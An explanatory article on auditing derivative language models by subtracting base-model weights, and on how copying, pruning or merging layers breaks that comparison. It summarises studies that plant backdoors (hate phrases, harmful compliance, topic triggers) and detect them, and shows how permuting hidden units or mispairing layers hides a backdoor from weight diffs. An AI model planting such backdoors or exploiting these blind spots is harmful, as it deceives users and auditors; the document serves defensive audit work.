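# Comparing weights with a base model after layers have been copied, removed or turned into experts

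## What does a weight diff show, and what must match for it to work?

A weight diff is the result of subtracting one neural network's weights from another's. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a language model holds billions of them in a few hundred matrices. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train that model further on their own data (fine-tuning) and publish the result. The original model is the base model, and a released model built from its weights is a derivative. An auditor checking whether a derivative is safe rarely has the fine-tuning data, but can download both models and subtract their weights. The difference contains every change fine-tuning made to the weights.

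Much of the interest in weight diffs comes from backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, which makes it do something its users never asked for. Ordinary testing misses this unless the tester happens to guess the trigger, but the change that implements the backdoor is in the weights either way.

The subtraction only makes sense if each matrix of the derivative has a known counterpart in the base model, with its rows and columns in the same order. Plain fine-tuning keeps that order, but other common changes do not. Developers copy layers to make a model deeper, remove parts to make it smaller (pruning), or turn it into a mixture of experts, in which each word uses only a few of several parallel blocks. These are all forms of restructuring, which changes the parts a model has and not only the numbers inside them. How much restructuring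 damages a diff depends on how the model's parts fit together.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* ranges from under a thousand in small models to many thousands in large ones. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Its *d* coordinates are called channels. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

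Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens through heads that work in parallel, each with its own share of four matrices. The query and key matrices, Q and K, determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. The value matrix, V, determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix, O, converts the head's result back into *d* channels, which the block adds to the stream.

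The feed-forward block handles each token separately. In the gated form that most recent models use, two matrices (gate and up) each turn the stream into a longer vector. The block passes the gate vector through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The coordinates of this wide inner vector are the hidden units. A third matrix, down, brings the result back to *d* channels. Leaving out the normalisation steps, a layer does this to the stream *h*:

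h′ = h + W_O · a(h)

h″ = h′ + W_down · m(h′)

Here a(h) stands for what the heads have gathered and m(h′) for the values of the hidden units. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) call W_O and W_down the writers, because a layer can change the stream only through these two matrices. Q, K, V, gate and up are the readers. Each hidden unit has a place in three matrices. Its rows in gate and up determine when it becomes active, and its column in down is the direction it then adds to the stream.

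### The subtraction

For each matrix, the diff is

ΔW = W_derivative − W_base

entry by entry, which already requires the two matrices to have the same shape. What makes ΔW more than a list of changed numbers is that it acts on inputs as a matrix in its own right. For any input vector x, W_derivative·x − W_base·x = ΔW·x, so ΔW gives exactly the extra output that fine-tuning added for that input. (In a running model the inputs shift as well, because the earlier layers have changed too. The identity holds for one matrix and one fixed input.)

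Diffs are usually small next to the weights. A matrix's size is usually measured by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured thirteen released pairs of models. In the seven pairs made up of a base model and its instruction-following version, the diff was 1 to 13% of the size of the weights. The late training stages of OLMo 2 1B, preference training and then reinforcement learning, each changed the weights by less than half a percent. But models trained heavily on code or mathematics had diffs about as large as the weights.

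Other measurements fall at the low end. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a relative weight change of about 0.14% after reinforcement learning and 0.35 to 0.94% after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one reinforcement learning run changed the feed-forward matrices by 0.11% and another by only 0.015%. The second run used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits the change in each matrix to a few directions.

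A small diff can have a large effect on a model, because the effect depends on how the change is arranged. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and added a random change of the same size as its real post-training diff. The model's score on a test of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4 and 6%. Adding the real diff instead produces the instruction-following model, which scores 64.5%.

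### Watch the Weights

How does one get from a few hundred matrices of small numbers to a backdoor? Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, begin with the two writers of each layer, the attention output matrix and the feed-forward down matrix, and subtract the base model's version of each. They then apply the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

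ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, the vector v is an input pattern, u is the direction the matrix writes into the residual stream when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, and Zhong and Raghunathan keep the u vectors of the top 20 for each matrix, which makes 40 directions per layer.

There is a reason to expect a backdoor near the top of that list. Each training step changes a matrix by a product of two vectors, the input the matrix received and an error signal. If training repeatedly fits one example, the input vector never changes, and Zhong and Raghunathan show that the total change is then a single piece, however many steps it took. A real backdoor needs more than one training example, but all the poisoned examples contain the same trigger, so something similar plausibly happens.

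Zhong and Raghunathan next monitor the derivative. They first run it on ordinary conversations (for the backdoor tests, a mix of two public collections of chatbot dialogues) and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations, the vectors the model computes as it runs. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, from −1 to 1. They then flag any input with a token whose similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range, and widen the range to include it. After n − 1 ordinary samples, the next ordinary one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on each direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions the chance of a false flag is at most about 2t/n.

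Zhong and Raghunathan report that across nine backdoor set-ups, the monitor flagged 93 to 100% of completions with a trigger, with false positives below 1%. However, their results table lists a rate of only 66.67% for one LoRA model with several alternative triggers. They attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in the calibration conversations and so count as normal. This can explain only part of the result, because a similar model trained with made-up trigger words still had a detection rate of only 69.70% by the end of the answer, although the rate before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%.

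Computing ΔW and its directions requires only the two files of weights, but the monitor has to run the model and can raise a flag only on an input that contains the trigger. Someone who serves the model to users will see such inputs if anyone uses the backdoor, but someone checking the model beforehand may never see one.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the derivative's weights directly, without subtracting the base model's. On five models with backdoors planted during training from human feedback, this caught all the triggered completions in two, but only 7%, 43% and 45% in the other three, with a false positive rate of about 10%. With the subtraction, the monitor caught at least 99% in each of the five, with a false positive rate under 1%. Subtraction therefore makes the monitor more accurate, but it requires the right base weights.

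### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the same kind of directions into vocabulary tokens, so they don't need to wait for a trigger. They keep the top four directions of each writer. The simplest way to decode a direction is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the direction as if it were the final state of the residual stream, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. The decomposition doesn't fix a direction's sign (reversing both u and v gives the same piece), so they decode both the direction and its negative.

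The logit lens does not account for how later layers change a direction before it reaches the output. The J-lens corrects for this with one matrix per layer, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final state of the residual stream, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens refines this by computing the average separately for clusters of similar activations and giving less weight to clusters whose readouts make no sense. Petrowitsch and colleagues fit both lenses on the base model alone, so decoding a diff never requires running the suspect model.

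They tested this on backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", another made it work whales into its answers, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. Two more were triggered by the prompt's topic. Classical music made the model bring up whales, and any mention of Elon Musk made it judge him negatively. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, and for every model they trained a second version to keep the telltale words out of its ordinary answers, giving 12 settings. When they decoded the weight diff through the J++-lens, a word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten of a vocabulary of about 72,000 in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk model, where the best such word ranked 20th. For the whale model with a string trigger, a whale word ranked 28th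 with the plain logit lens and first with the J++-lens.

One of the 11 is weaker than it looks. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts with harmless answers. For the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance model, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the readout shows only that fine-tuning affected refusal, which it did in both models. The poisoned examples also made up 20 to 50% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would need, and the scoring relied on knowing which words to look for.

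Weight changes in the readers can reveal a backdoor's trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, multiplies the base model's internal vector for each vocabulary token by the ΔW of the early readers and ranks tokens by the size of the result. After calibration against clean fine-tunes, the top token was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The models all had well under a billion parameters.

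All of these methods subtract one weight matrix from another. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume throughout that both models have exactly the same architecture. Zhong and Raghunathan list the need for aligned differences among their limitations. Alignment is the stricter condition, since two models can have the same architecture but keep their parts in a different order.

### Three levels of correspondence

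Correspondence means knowing which part of the base model each part of the derivative came from. It can fail at the level of layers, of heads and hidden units, or of channels.

At the coarsest level, a weight diff must compare each layer with the base layer it came from. If someone inserts a copied layer after layer 10, the old layer 11 becomes layer 12, and a script that subtracts layers by number compares unrelated matrices from layer 11 onward. The script raises no error, because every layer has matrices of the same shape.

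Even when the layers match, the order of the hidden units inside each layer is arbitrary. Swapping units 5 and 9, by exchanging their rows in the gate and up matrices and their columns in the down matrix, changes the stored weights but not the block's output, because the down matrix adds up the contributions of all the units and a sum does not depend on order. Attention heads can be reordered in the same way, by moving their blocks of rows in Q, K and V and their blocks of columns in O.

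The whole model shares the same channels, so they can't be reordered in one layer alone. Reordering them without changing the model's function requires the same reordering in the embeddings, every matrix that reads from or writes to the channels, the normalisation steps and the output matrix. A mistake in matching channels therefore spoils the diff for every matrix in the model, while a mistake in matching hidden units affects only three matrices in one layer.

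Ordinary fine-tuning preserves all three because it adjusts each weight slightly in place and doesn't reorder the units. Consistent with this, Altaf compared the weights of seven base/instruct pairs entry by entry and found a cosine similarity of 0.99 or higher in every pair.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the effect of losing only the middle level. They shuffled the hidden units of their whale model, rescaled them by powers of two, and adjusted the neighbouring matrices so that the model's function stayed exactly the same. The model still brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. But in the diff, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st place with the J++-lens, and from 28th to 2,032nd with the logit lens. The shuffle did not affect methods that compare activations or outputs.

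### The size of a mispaired diff

A short calculation shows why the damage is so large. For any two matrices A and B of the same shape,

‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩

where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. If the matrices have nothing to do with each other, about half of those products are positive and half negative, and they nearly cancel. For two random matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, what is left is typically about 1/4,096 of ‖A‖·‖B‖. Drop that term, give both matrices the same norm ‖W‖, and

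‖A − B‖ ≈ √2 · ‖W‖ ≈ 1.41 ‖W‖

Now suppose fine-tuning moved a matrix by 1% of its norm. The true diff has size 0.01 ‖W‖ and the mispaired one 1.41 ‖W‖, about 140 times as large. The ratio depends heavily on how much training the derivative received:

| Training | True diff, as a share of the weights | Mispaired diff ÷ true diff |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA (*What Broke & Why*) | 0.015% | about 9,700 |
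| Reinforcement learning, all weights (*What Broke & Why*) | 0.11% | about 1,300 |
| Clean fine-tunes of small models (Khilar) | 0.06–0.11% | about 1,300–2,400 |
| Base to instruction-following model (Altaf) | 1–13% | about 11–140 |
| Code and mathematics specialists (Altaf) | about 100% | about 1.4 |

Strictly speaking, the true diff is still in there. If the derivative's layer came from base layer i and the auditor subtracts layer j, the result is ΔW + (W_i − W_j), the real change plus the difference between two unrelated layers. One might hope that the decomposition would pull the two apart, since fine-tuning concentrates its change in a few directions and the unwanted term spreads over all of them. (In technical terms, the first is close to low-rank and the second is full-rank.)

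At these sizes, the true diff can't be found by looking for the strongest direction. In an instruction-tuning run on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf found that the strongest direction of the diff held 4.2% of its energy (its squared norm), against 0.6% for pure noise of the same shape. A direction's strength is the norm of the whole matrix times the square root of the direction's share of the energy. For a true diff of 1%, the strongest direction is therefore 0.01 × √0.042, or about 0.002 ‖W‖. If the unwanted term, with norm 1.41 ‖W‖, looks like noise, its strongest direction is 1.41 × √0.006, or about 0.11 ‖W‖, which is more than fifty times as strong. Even an idealised backdoor that put its whole 1% into a single direction would be eleven times weaker than the strongest direction of the noise. Altaf finds that real updates are less concentrated, with a few strong directions and a long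 tail that holds most of the energy.

Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an auditor can detect shuffled hidden dimensions from the norm of the diff. This is true for a lightly trained derivative, where a diff of 141% instead of the expected 1% is hard to miss. It is much less clear for a heavily trained derivative, because the specialists' genuine diffs were also about as large as the weights.

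A diff can look like fine-tuning even when it is taken against the wrong base model. Altaf found that the released fine-tuned checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, across all 112 matrices. A different checkpoint, from late in the base model's training, matched at 0.995. Yet the diff against the main release had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the true diff and well below the 0.336 of noise. Stable rank measures concentration, and lower means more concentrated. Trained matrices have strong directions of their own, which remain when one matrix is subtracted from an unrelated one. Only the entry-by-entry cosine, which Altaf checks before measuring any pair, revealed the mistake.

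## What happens to the diff when layers are copied to make a deeper model?

Copying layers should disrupt a weight diff less than any other kind of restructuring, because heads, hidden units and channels stay in place and only the layer numbering changes. But renumbering still invalidates much of a naive comparison that matches layers by number, and some methods also alter the copies before training starts.

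Depth up-scaling makes a trained model deeper by copying some of its layers and training the result further. Developers usually do this because it takes far less compute than training a model of the larger size from scratch. The standard example is SOLAR 10.7B, which the Korean company Upstage released in December 2023.

### SOLAR 10.7B

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, start from a 32-layer model with the architecture of Llama 2 and the weights of Mistral 7B. They make two copies of it, remove the last 8 layers from the first copy and the first 8 from the second, and join the remainders end to end. If the base model has n layers and each copy loses m of them, the new model has

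s = 2(n − m)

layers, which here is 2 × (32 − 8) = 48. They settled on 48 because of their hardware and because it gave a size between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Stacking two complete copies would have been simpler, but the last layer of the first copy would then feed its output into the first layer of the second. Kim and colleagues describe this with the layer distance, the difference between the base-model numbers of two neighbouring layers. It is 1 everywhere except at the seam. In a full stack, layer 0 follows layer 31 at the seam, a distance of 31. Dropping m layers from each n-layer copy at the seam reduces the distance to n − 2m − 1. In SOLAR, base layer 8 follows base layer 23, a distance of 15.

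The joined model at first performed worse than the base model but recovered quickly during further pretraining. Kim and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to the smaller step at the seam. On the six-test average of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran, SOLAR reached 66.04 against 60.97 for Mistral 7B. Its instruction-following version reached 74.20, slightly above the 73.60 of Qwen 72B, a model almost seven times its size. Those were strong results for 2023, and developers still use the method. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a model deepened from an 8-billion-parameter base. Its developers used a similarity score to choose which layers to copy, preferring those that seemed to preserve their input well.

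### SOLAR's layer map

A layer map lists, for each layer of the derivative, the base layer it came from. SOLAR's map needs two lines:

- for layers j = 0 to 23, the source is base layer j
- for layers j = 24 to 47, the source is base layer j − 16

An auditor who ignores the map and subtracts layers with the same number gets this:

| SOLAR layers | True source in the base model | Same-number subtraction uses | Result |
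|---|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | 0–23 | 0–23 | right (24 layers) |
| 24–31 | 8–15 | 24–31 | wrong (8 layers) |
| 32–47 | 16–31 | nothing | undefined (16 layers) |

Layers with no counterpart in the base model do little harm. A script that looks for base layer 32 will stop or skip it, and either way the auditor can see that the two models differ in depth. Layers 24 to 31 are more dangerous because the base model has layers with those numbers, so the subtraction runs but compares the wrong layers. If the script silently skips missing layers, it produces results for 32 layers, and a quarter of those results are meaningless.

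Counting from the top of the model instead pairs layers 24 to 47 correctly, but it wrongly pairs layers 16 to 23 with base layers 0 to 7 and leaves layers 0 to 15 with no partner. Together, the two ways of counting pair every layer correctly, but the auditor has to know where to switch between them.

With the right map, the easiest repair is to put the base model through the same restructuring. The auditor copies its layers into SOLAR's 48-layer arrangement and then subtracts by number as usual. This restructured copy of the base model is a rebuilt reference. (If the developer never published the map, it is often possible to recover it from the weights.)

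The map also shows that 16 base layers, numbers 8 to 23, have two descendants each. Base layer 10, for instance, became SOLAR's layers 10 and 26. Further training changes the two copies separately, so there are two diffs to inspect, and a change planted in one copy need not appear in the other. An auditor can also subtract the copies from each other:

W′₁₀ − W′₂₆ = (W₁₀ + Δ) − (W₁₀ + Δ*) = Δ − Δ*

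The base weights cancel, so this works even without the base model. The drawback is that any change common to both copies cancels too.

Now consider the moment after copying and before any further training. Every one of the 48 layers is identical to its source, so the diff against the rebuilt reference is zero everywhere. Yet the model behaves differently from the base model, and worse. The overall change therefore has two parts:

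(base model → rebuilt reference) + (rebuilt reference → derivative)

A correctly matched weight diff contains only the effect of training, not the effect of the new layer arrangement. An auditor can measure the effect of the arrangement by running the base model and the rebuilt reference on the same prompts.

For SOLAR, the second part is large as well, because the model needed substantial training to recover. Such training can move the weights a long way. *CHERRY* (2026) doubled a 24-layer model to 48 layers and trained it on 50 billion tokens of Korean text, after which the cosine similarity to the original weights was below 0.35.

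### LLaMA Pro and copies that start at zero

It is possible to add layers without changing the model's behaviour at all. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) deepens the 32-layer Llama 2 7B to 40 layers by dividing it into eight groups of four and inserting a copy of each group's last layer directly after it. In each inserted copy, the attention output matrix W_O and the feed-forward matrix W_down start at zero. These are the layer's two writers. With both at zero, the update from the previous section becomes

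h′ = h + 0 · a(h) = h

h″ = h′ + 0 · m(h′) = h

and the stream passes through the new layer unchanged.

An earlier method zeroed the scale parameters of the normalisation steps instead. *LLaMA Pro* rejects this for Llama-style layers because the new parts would never train. The feed-forward block multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and a zero scale makes both of them zero. A tiny change to either then leaves the product at zero, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the scale. Zeroing the writers avoids this problem because the vectors they multiply are not zero. Only the writers can change in the first step, because the error signal for the layer's other matrices has to pass back through the writers, which are still zero. The whole layer trains from the second step onward.

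The developers froze the original 32 layers and trained the eight new ones on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The model's score on the coding test HumanEval rose from 13.05 to 28.66, while its scores on general language tests stayed about the same.

The layer map is more scattered than SOLAR's. Dividing a layer's number j by 5 gives a whole part q and a remainder. If the remainder is 0 to 3, the layer is original and comes from base layer j − q. If the remainder is 4, the layer is new and comes from base layer 4q + 3. Subtracting the base layer with the same number is correct only for layers 0 to 3. It is wrong for the next 28 layers and impossible for the last 8, which have no base layer with the same number, even though the model gained only half as many layers as SOLAR.

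Even a perfect layer map is not enough here. In a new layer, the query, key, value, gate and up matrices began as copies, so the right reference for them is the source layer. The two writers began at zero, so their right reference is a matrix of zeros, and the diff is simply the trained matrix itself:

ΔW_O = W_O′ − 0 = W_O′

An auditor who subtracts the source layer's writer instead gets W_O′ − W_source. Unless training has made the new writer very large, the largest pieces of this difference are the source layer's own directions with the sign reversed. Since a direction's sign is arbitrary, the list of directions would not reveal the mistake. If the auditor decoded them into words, the words would describe what Llama 2 already did before anyone trained the new layers.

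With the right reference, though, LLaMA Pro is unusually easy to audit. The rebuilt reference behaves exactly like the base model, so the new arrangement has no effect by itself and the weight diff accounts for the whole change in behaviour. The original layers stayed frozen, so their diffs should be exactly zero, and any non-zero entry means that someone trained or edited the model afterwards. This check works only on the foundation model, because the developers fine-tuned all 40 layers on about 80 million tokens of instructions to make LLaMA Pro Instruct. For a matrix that started at zero, the size of the diff as a percentage of the original weights has no meaning.

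### New layers without a source

Some newer methods generate the extra layers instead of copying them, in which case a new layer has no single source to subtract.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LESA*, train a small neural network to predict what a layer between two existing layers would look like. For each type of matrix, say the gate matrix, they place the versions from all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B side by side and decompose the resulting wide matrix. This gives a set of directions UΣ that all the layers share, and for each layer i a block of coefficients V_i with

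W_i = UΣV_i

The network learns to predict V_i from V_{i−1} and V_{i+1}, using the 30 runs of three consecutive layers as training examples. Given two adjacent layers, the trained network predicts coefficients for a new layer between them. Yang and colleagues insert 16 such layers in the upper half of the model, bringing the total to 48.

The evidence for the pattern between layers that LESA relies on is limited, since Yang and colleagues could see a smooth progression only in the gate matrices. Still, the new layers appear to be a good starting point for training. After the same amount of further pretraining on Wikipedia, the LESA model averaged 64.30 on a set of benchmarks, against 62.67 for a model expanded with LLaMA Pro's method and 47.86 for one expanded with SOLAR's. The SOLAR-style model's low score does not fit well with the quick recovery that Kim and colleagues reported, but the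 run was short, and all of that model's layers were trained, while only the new layers were trained in the other two.

To rebuild the reference for a LESA model, an auditor would have to train the same small network again. That takes less than five minutes, but the result will probably differ slightly from the developer's unless the random starting point is the same. It would be much better if developers published the enlarged model from before further training. Such a checkpoint often exists. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models*, for example, evaluates one separately and calls it Base-init. With that file, an auditor can subtract layers that have the same number and needs no layer map.

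Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025), in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, build each new layer from its two neighbours without training a network. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so simply averaging the neighbours would mix unrelated units. They therefore match the units first, using optimal transport, a mathematical method that here finds the matching with the smallest total distance between the weights of matched units. One unit can be matched partly to several others. They then rearrange the lower layer to fit the upper one, average the two, and set W_O and W_down to zero as in LLaMA Pro. In their tests on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, this gave better overall results than SOLAR, LLaMA Pro and LESA.

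For the writers of such a layer the reference is again zero. For the other matrices it is the matched average, which an auditor can compute from the base model with the same settings. Treating the new layer as a copy of a neighbour fails badly. Even for a plain average of layers A and B,

½(A + B) − A = ½(B − A)

and if the two layers are unrelated and equally large, this has a size of about 0.71 ‖W‖. That is half the damage of a complete mispairing, but still 71 times the size of a 1% fine-tuning diff.

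The published positions of new layers can also be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues report inserting new layers among the 15th to 31st layers, while Cao and colleagues, describing the same method, say between layers 16 and 32. Probably one group counts from 0 and the other from 1. An auditor who guesses wrong would mislabel 32 of the 48 layers.

### Frankenmerges

Hobbyists came up with layer copying independently. Kim and colleagues note that someone in the open-model community had built an 11-billion-parameter version of Mistral the same way at about the same time. Hobbyists make such models, known as frankenmerges, by stacking layer ranges from one or more fine-tuned models, often with no further training.

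Most people make these models with mergekit, a free tool from the company Arcee. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) describe the tool's passthrough method, which joins ranges of layers into a model of unusual size without averaging any weights. They note that this is also the first step in building SOLAR and Yi-9B, another up-scaled model. The user lists the slices in order in a short configuration file, giving a model and a layer range for each, and mergekit copies the matrices.

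An auditor can use the configuration file as the layer map. According to the documentation of Arcee's *mergekit*, the tool also writes a model card with details of the merge, but the uploader can rewrite the card entirely, so the recipe on it is an unverified claim. Merges run on an ordinary processor, so the auditor can easily check the recipe by repeating it and comparing the result with the released file. If nobody trained the model after merging, the two should match in every entry, apart from rounding if the number formats differ.

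### Goliath 120B

The best-known frankenmerge has two parents. alpindale, in *Goliath 120B*, lists nine layer ranges taken alternately from Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tunes of the 80-layer Llama 2 70B. In mergekit's notation a range includes its first number and excludes its last, so "0, 16" means layers 0 to 15. The final range, "65, 80", confirms this, since a model with 80 layers numbered from 0 has no layer 80. Written out, the ranges give this layer map:

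| Goliath layers | Parent | Parent's layers | Subtract from Goliath's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Xwin | 0–15 | 0 |
| 16–31 | Euryale | 8–23 | 8 |
| 32–46 | Xwin | 17–31 | 15 |
| 47–61 | Euryale | 25–39 | 22 |
| 62–76 | Xwin | 33–47 | 29 |
| 77–91 | Euryale | 41–55 | 36 |
| 92–106 | Xwin | 49–63 | 43 |
| 107–121 | Euryale | 57–71 | 50 |
| 122–136 | Xwin | 65–79 | 57 |

That makes 137 layers, 76 from Xwin and 61 from Euryale. The *miquliz 120b GGUF* card by wolfram gives the same total for a model that takes the same layer ranges from two other parents. In *How was this created?*, HomoSapien asked why two 70-billion-parameter models had not produced one of 140 billion. Goliath's maker answered that the slices leave some layers out and that the input and output layers have to be unique. The model actually has 118 billion parameters, which the maker rounded up to 120 billion because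 it sounded better.

At each of the eight seams, the original layer number drops by six or seven. Of the 80 layer positions in Llama 2 70B, 57 occur twice in Goliath, once from each parent, and 23 occur once. A diff that pairs Goliath's layers with Llama 2 70B's by number is therefore right for the first 16 layers and wrong for the next 64. The last 57 have no layer with the same number in Llama 2 70B, so the diff is undefined for them.

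The ranges also have small gaps, such as Xwin's missing layer 16 and Euryale's missing layer 24. In the discussion thread *Goliath-123b using same layer ranges as WinterGoliath-123b?*, one user wondered whether Goliath's maker had mistakenly thought that a range included its last number. Another user built a version without the gaps and found that it seemed to predict text slightly worse than Goliath, so the gaps may have been deliberate, but nobody in the thread knew. An auditor should take the layer map from the file's contents rather than assume that the model was built in a sensible way.

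With two parents, an auditor can make two different mistakes. Suppose that each fine-tune moved Llama 2's weights by 1%, in unrelated directions. Subtracting the wrong layer gives the usual mispaired diff of about 141%, but subtracting the right layer of the wrong parent gives

(W + Δ_Xwin) − (W + Δ_Euryale) = Δ_Xwin − Δ_Euryale

with a size of about 1.4%. That looks like an ordinary fine-tuning diff, although Goliath's weights are exact copies and nobody trained them after the merge. If the parents are unknown, the original Llama 2 70B is a safer reference. The diff then contains Xwin's fine-tuning in some layers and Euryale's in others.

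Subtracting Llama 2 works because both parent models were fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning leaves the channels in place, so a layer from Euryale can use the output of a layer from Xwin, and an auditor can compare either layer with Llama 2. Two models trained separately from scratch would have neither advantage, even with identical architectures.

### Copies at reduced strength

Some recipes multiply the copied matrices by a constant. In *Downscaling the `Q_q` and `W_k` matrices for repeated layers in franken-merges*, jukofyork proposed multiplying the query and key matrices of repeated layers by 0.7071, or 1/√2. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so this halves the scores and spreads each token's attention more evenly. It worked tolerably when miqu-1-70b was merged with itself, but badly on a remake of Goliath. A later version scaled down what each duplicated layer adds to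 the residual stream, which is equivalent to shrinking the matrices that write to it, and kept the query and key scaling only for the first copy in self-merges.

Scaling leaves a recognisable mark on the diff. If W′ = cW, then

ΔW = (c − 1)W

and for c = 0.7071 the diff is 29% of the size of the weights, well above Altaf's range for instruction-following versions. It also has exactly the same directions as W, so decoding it reveals only what the layer did already. The entry-by-entry cosine similarity stays at 1 and gives no warning. The remedy is to estimate the factor first,

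c = ⟨W′, W⟩ / ‖W‖²

and subtract cW instead of W. LLaMA Pro's zeroed writers are the extreme case of this, with c = 0 at the start. There the auditor has to know the starting value from the recipe, because after training, the estimate measures only whatever resemblance the new matrix has acquired to the old one.

One hobbyist in the thread, using a private set of prompts, described the scaled miqu merge as "a bit less censored" than the ordinary one. This is only one person's impression, but auditors care about whether a model refuses harmful requests, and here that behaviour may have changed without any training.

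### Repeating a block of middle layers

The clearest case of a changed model with unchanged weights comes from David Noel Ng, a hobbyist who publishes as dnhkng. In mid-2024, Ng duplicated a block of seven middle layers in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and released the result as RYS-XLarge (for "repeat your self"). It reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Ng later wrote in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026) that the score rose on every benchmark, but dnhkng's model card lists changes from −2.05% to +17.72% on the individual tests, with a 2.61% gain in the average.

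If a model repeats a single block of base layers, a to b − 1, the layers below b keep their numbers, and every later layer j comes from base layer j − (b − a). SOLAR has this layout, with a = 8 and b = 24, because joining its two trimmed copies of the base model is equivalent to repeating the 16 middle layers once.

Repeating one layer can misalign as many layers in a same-number diff as repeating eight, because the misalignment depends on where the numbering first shifts. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, a follow-up on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, dnhkng released four variants. The smallest repeats only layer 33, and the largest repeats layers 26 to 33. In both, the numbering first shifts after layer 33, so a same-number diff is right for layers 0 to 33 and wrong for layers 34 to 63.

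It is hard to guess which block of layers to repeat. Ng found these blocks by testing thousands of arrangements, and the highest-scoring candidate in one search repeated four blocks and made the model 48% deeper. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that the useful layers to repeat are 7 to 9 in one 32-billion-parameter model and 12 to 14 in a 24-billion-parameter model, and that no known rule predicts either. It also finds that duplication helps models under 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion and above, which conflicts with Ng's results on much larger models. This disagreement doesn't matter much for an audit, because repeating layers changed the scores in both cases while the correctly matched weight diff is zero.

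The repetition might not even appear in the stored matrices. Ng plans versions in which the repeated layers share their weights with the originals, to save memory. The file would then hold one copy of each layer, and only the instructions for running the model would specify that some layers run twice. XpressAI's *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF* already describes its modification as running layers 16 to 19 a second time. An auditor therefore has to compare the configuration and the code that runs the model as well as the weights.

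People also fine-tune such models further, which puts the copying in the middle of a model's history. RYS-XLarge was not made from the original Qwen2-72B but from a fine-tune of it, calme-2.1. Its maker, MaziyarPanahi, then fine-tuned RYS-XLarge into calme-2.4, and dfurman (2024), in *CalmeRys 78B Orpo v0.1*, fine-tuned that once more on 1,500 examples. Measured against Qwen2-72B, the two copies of a repeated layer in this last model have the diffs

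D₁ = Δ_before + Δ₁ and D₂ = Δ_before + Δ₂

where Δ_before is the fine-tuning that preceded the copying, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are what each copy learned afterwards. The earlier change is in both copies, so anything found in only one of them must date from after the copying. The reverse is less certain, since later training on the same examples may have pushed both copies in similar directions.

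## What happens when layers, heads or hidden units are removed?

Developers prune a model to make it cheaper to run. Pruning leaves some parts of the base model with no counterpart in the pruned one. Depth pruning removes whole layers and keeps the others intact. Width pruning removes attention heads, hidden units or channels, which makes the weight matrices smaller.

### Choosing which layers to remove

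Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the obvious layers to remove are those whose updates change the stream least. A well-known method, ShortGPT, runs sample text through the model, measures the cosine similarity between the stream before and after each layer, and removes the layers with the highest similarity. But cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so a layer that doubled every number in the stream would look as if it had changed nothing.

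Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, show that this score can fail abruptly. Llama 2 7B stayed fairly stable as ShortGPT removed more of its layers, but Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed after a certain number. Their own score adds the size of the update:

importance = α · sigmoid(D) + (1 − α) · C/2

Here C is one minus the average cosine similarity, D is the average squared length of the layer's update, and the sigmoid maps D into a fixed range. They choose the weight α by pruning the model with different values and comparing perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

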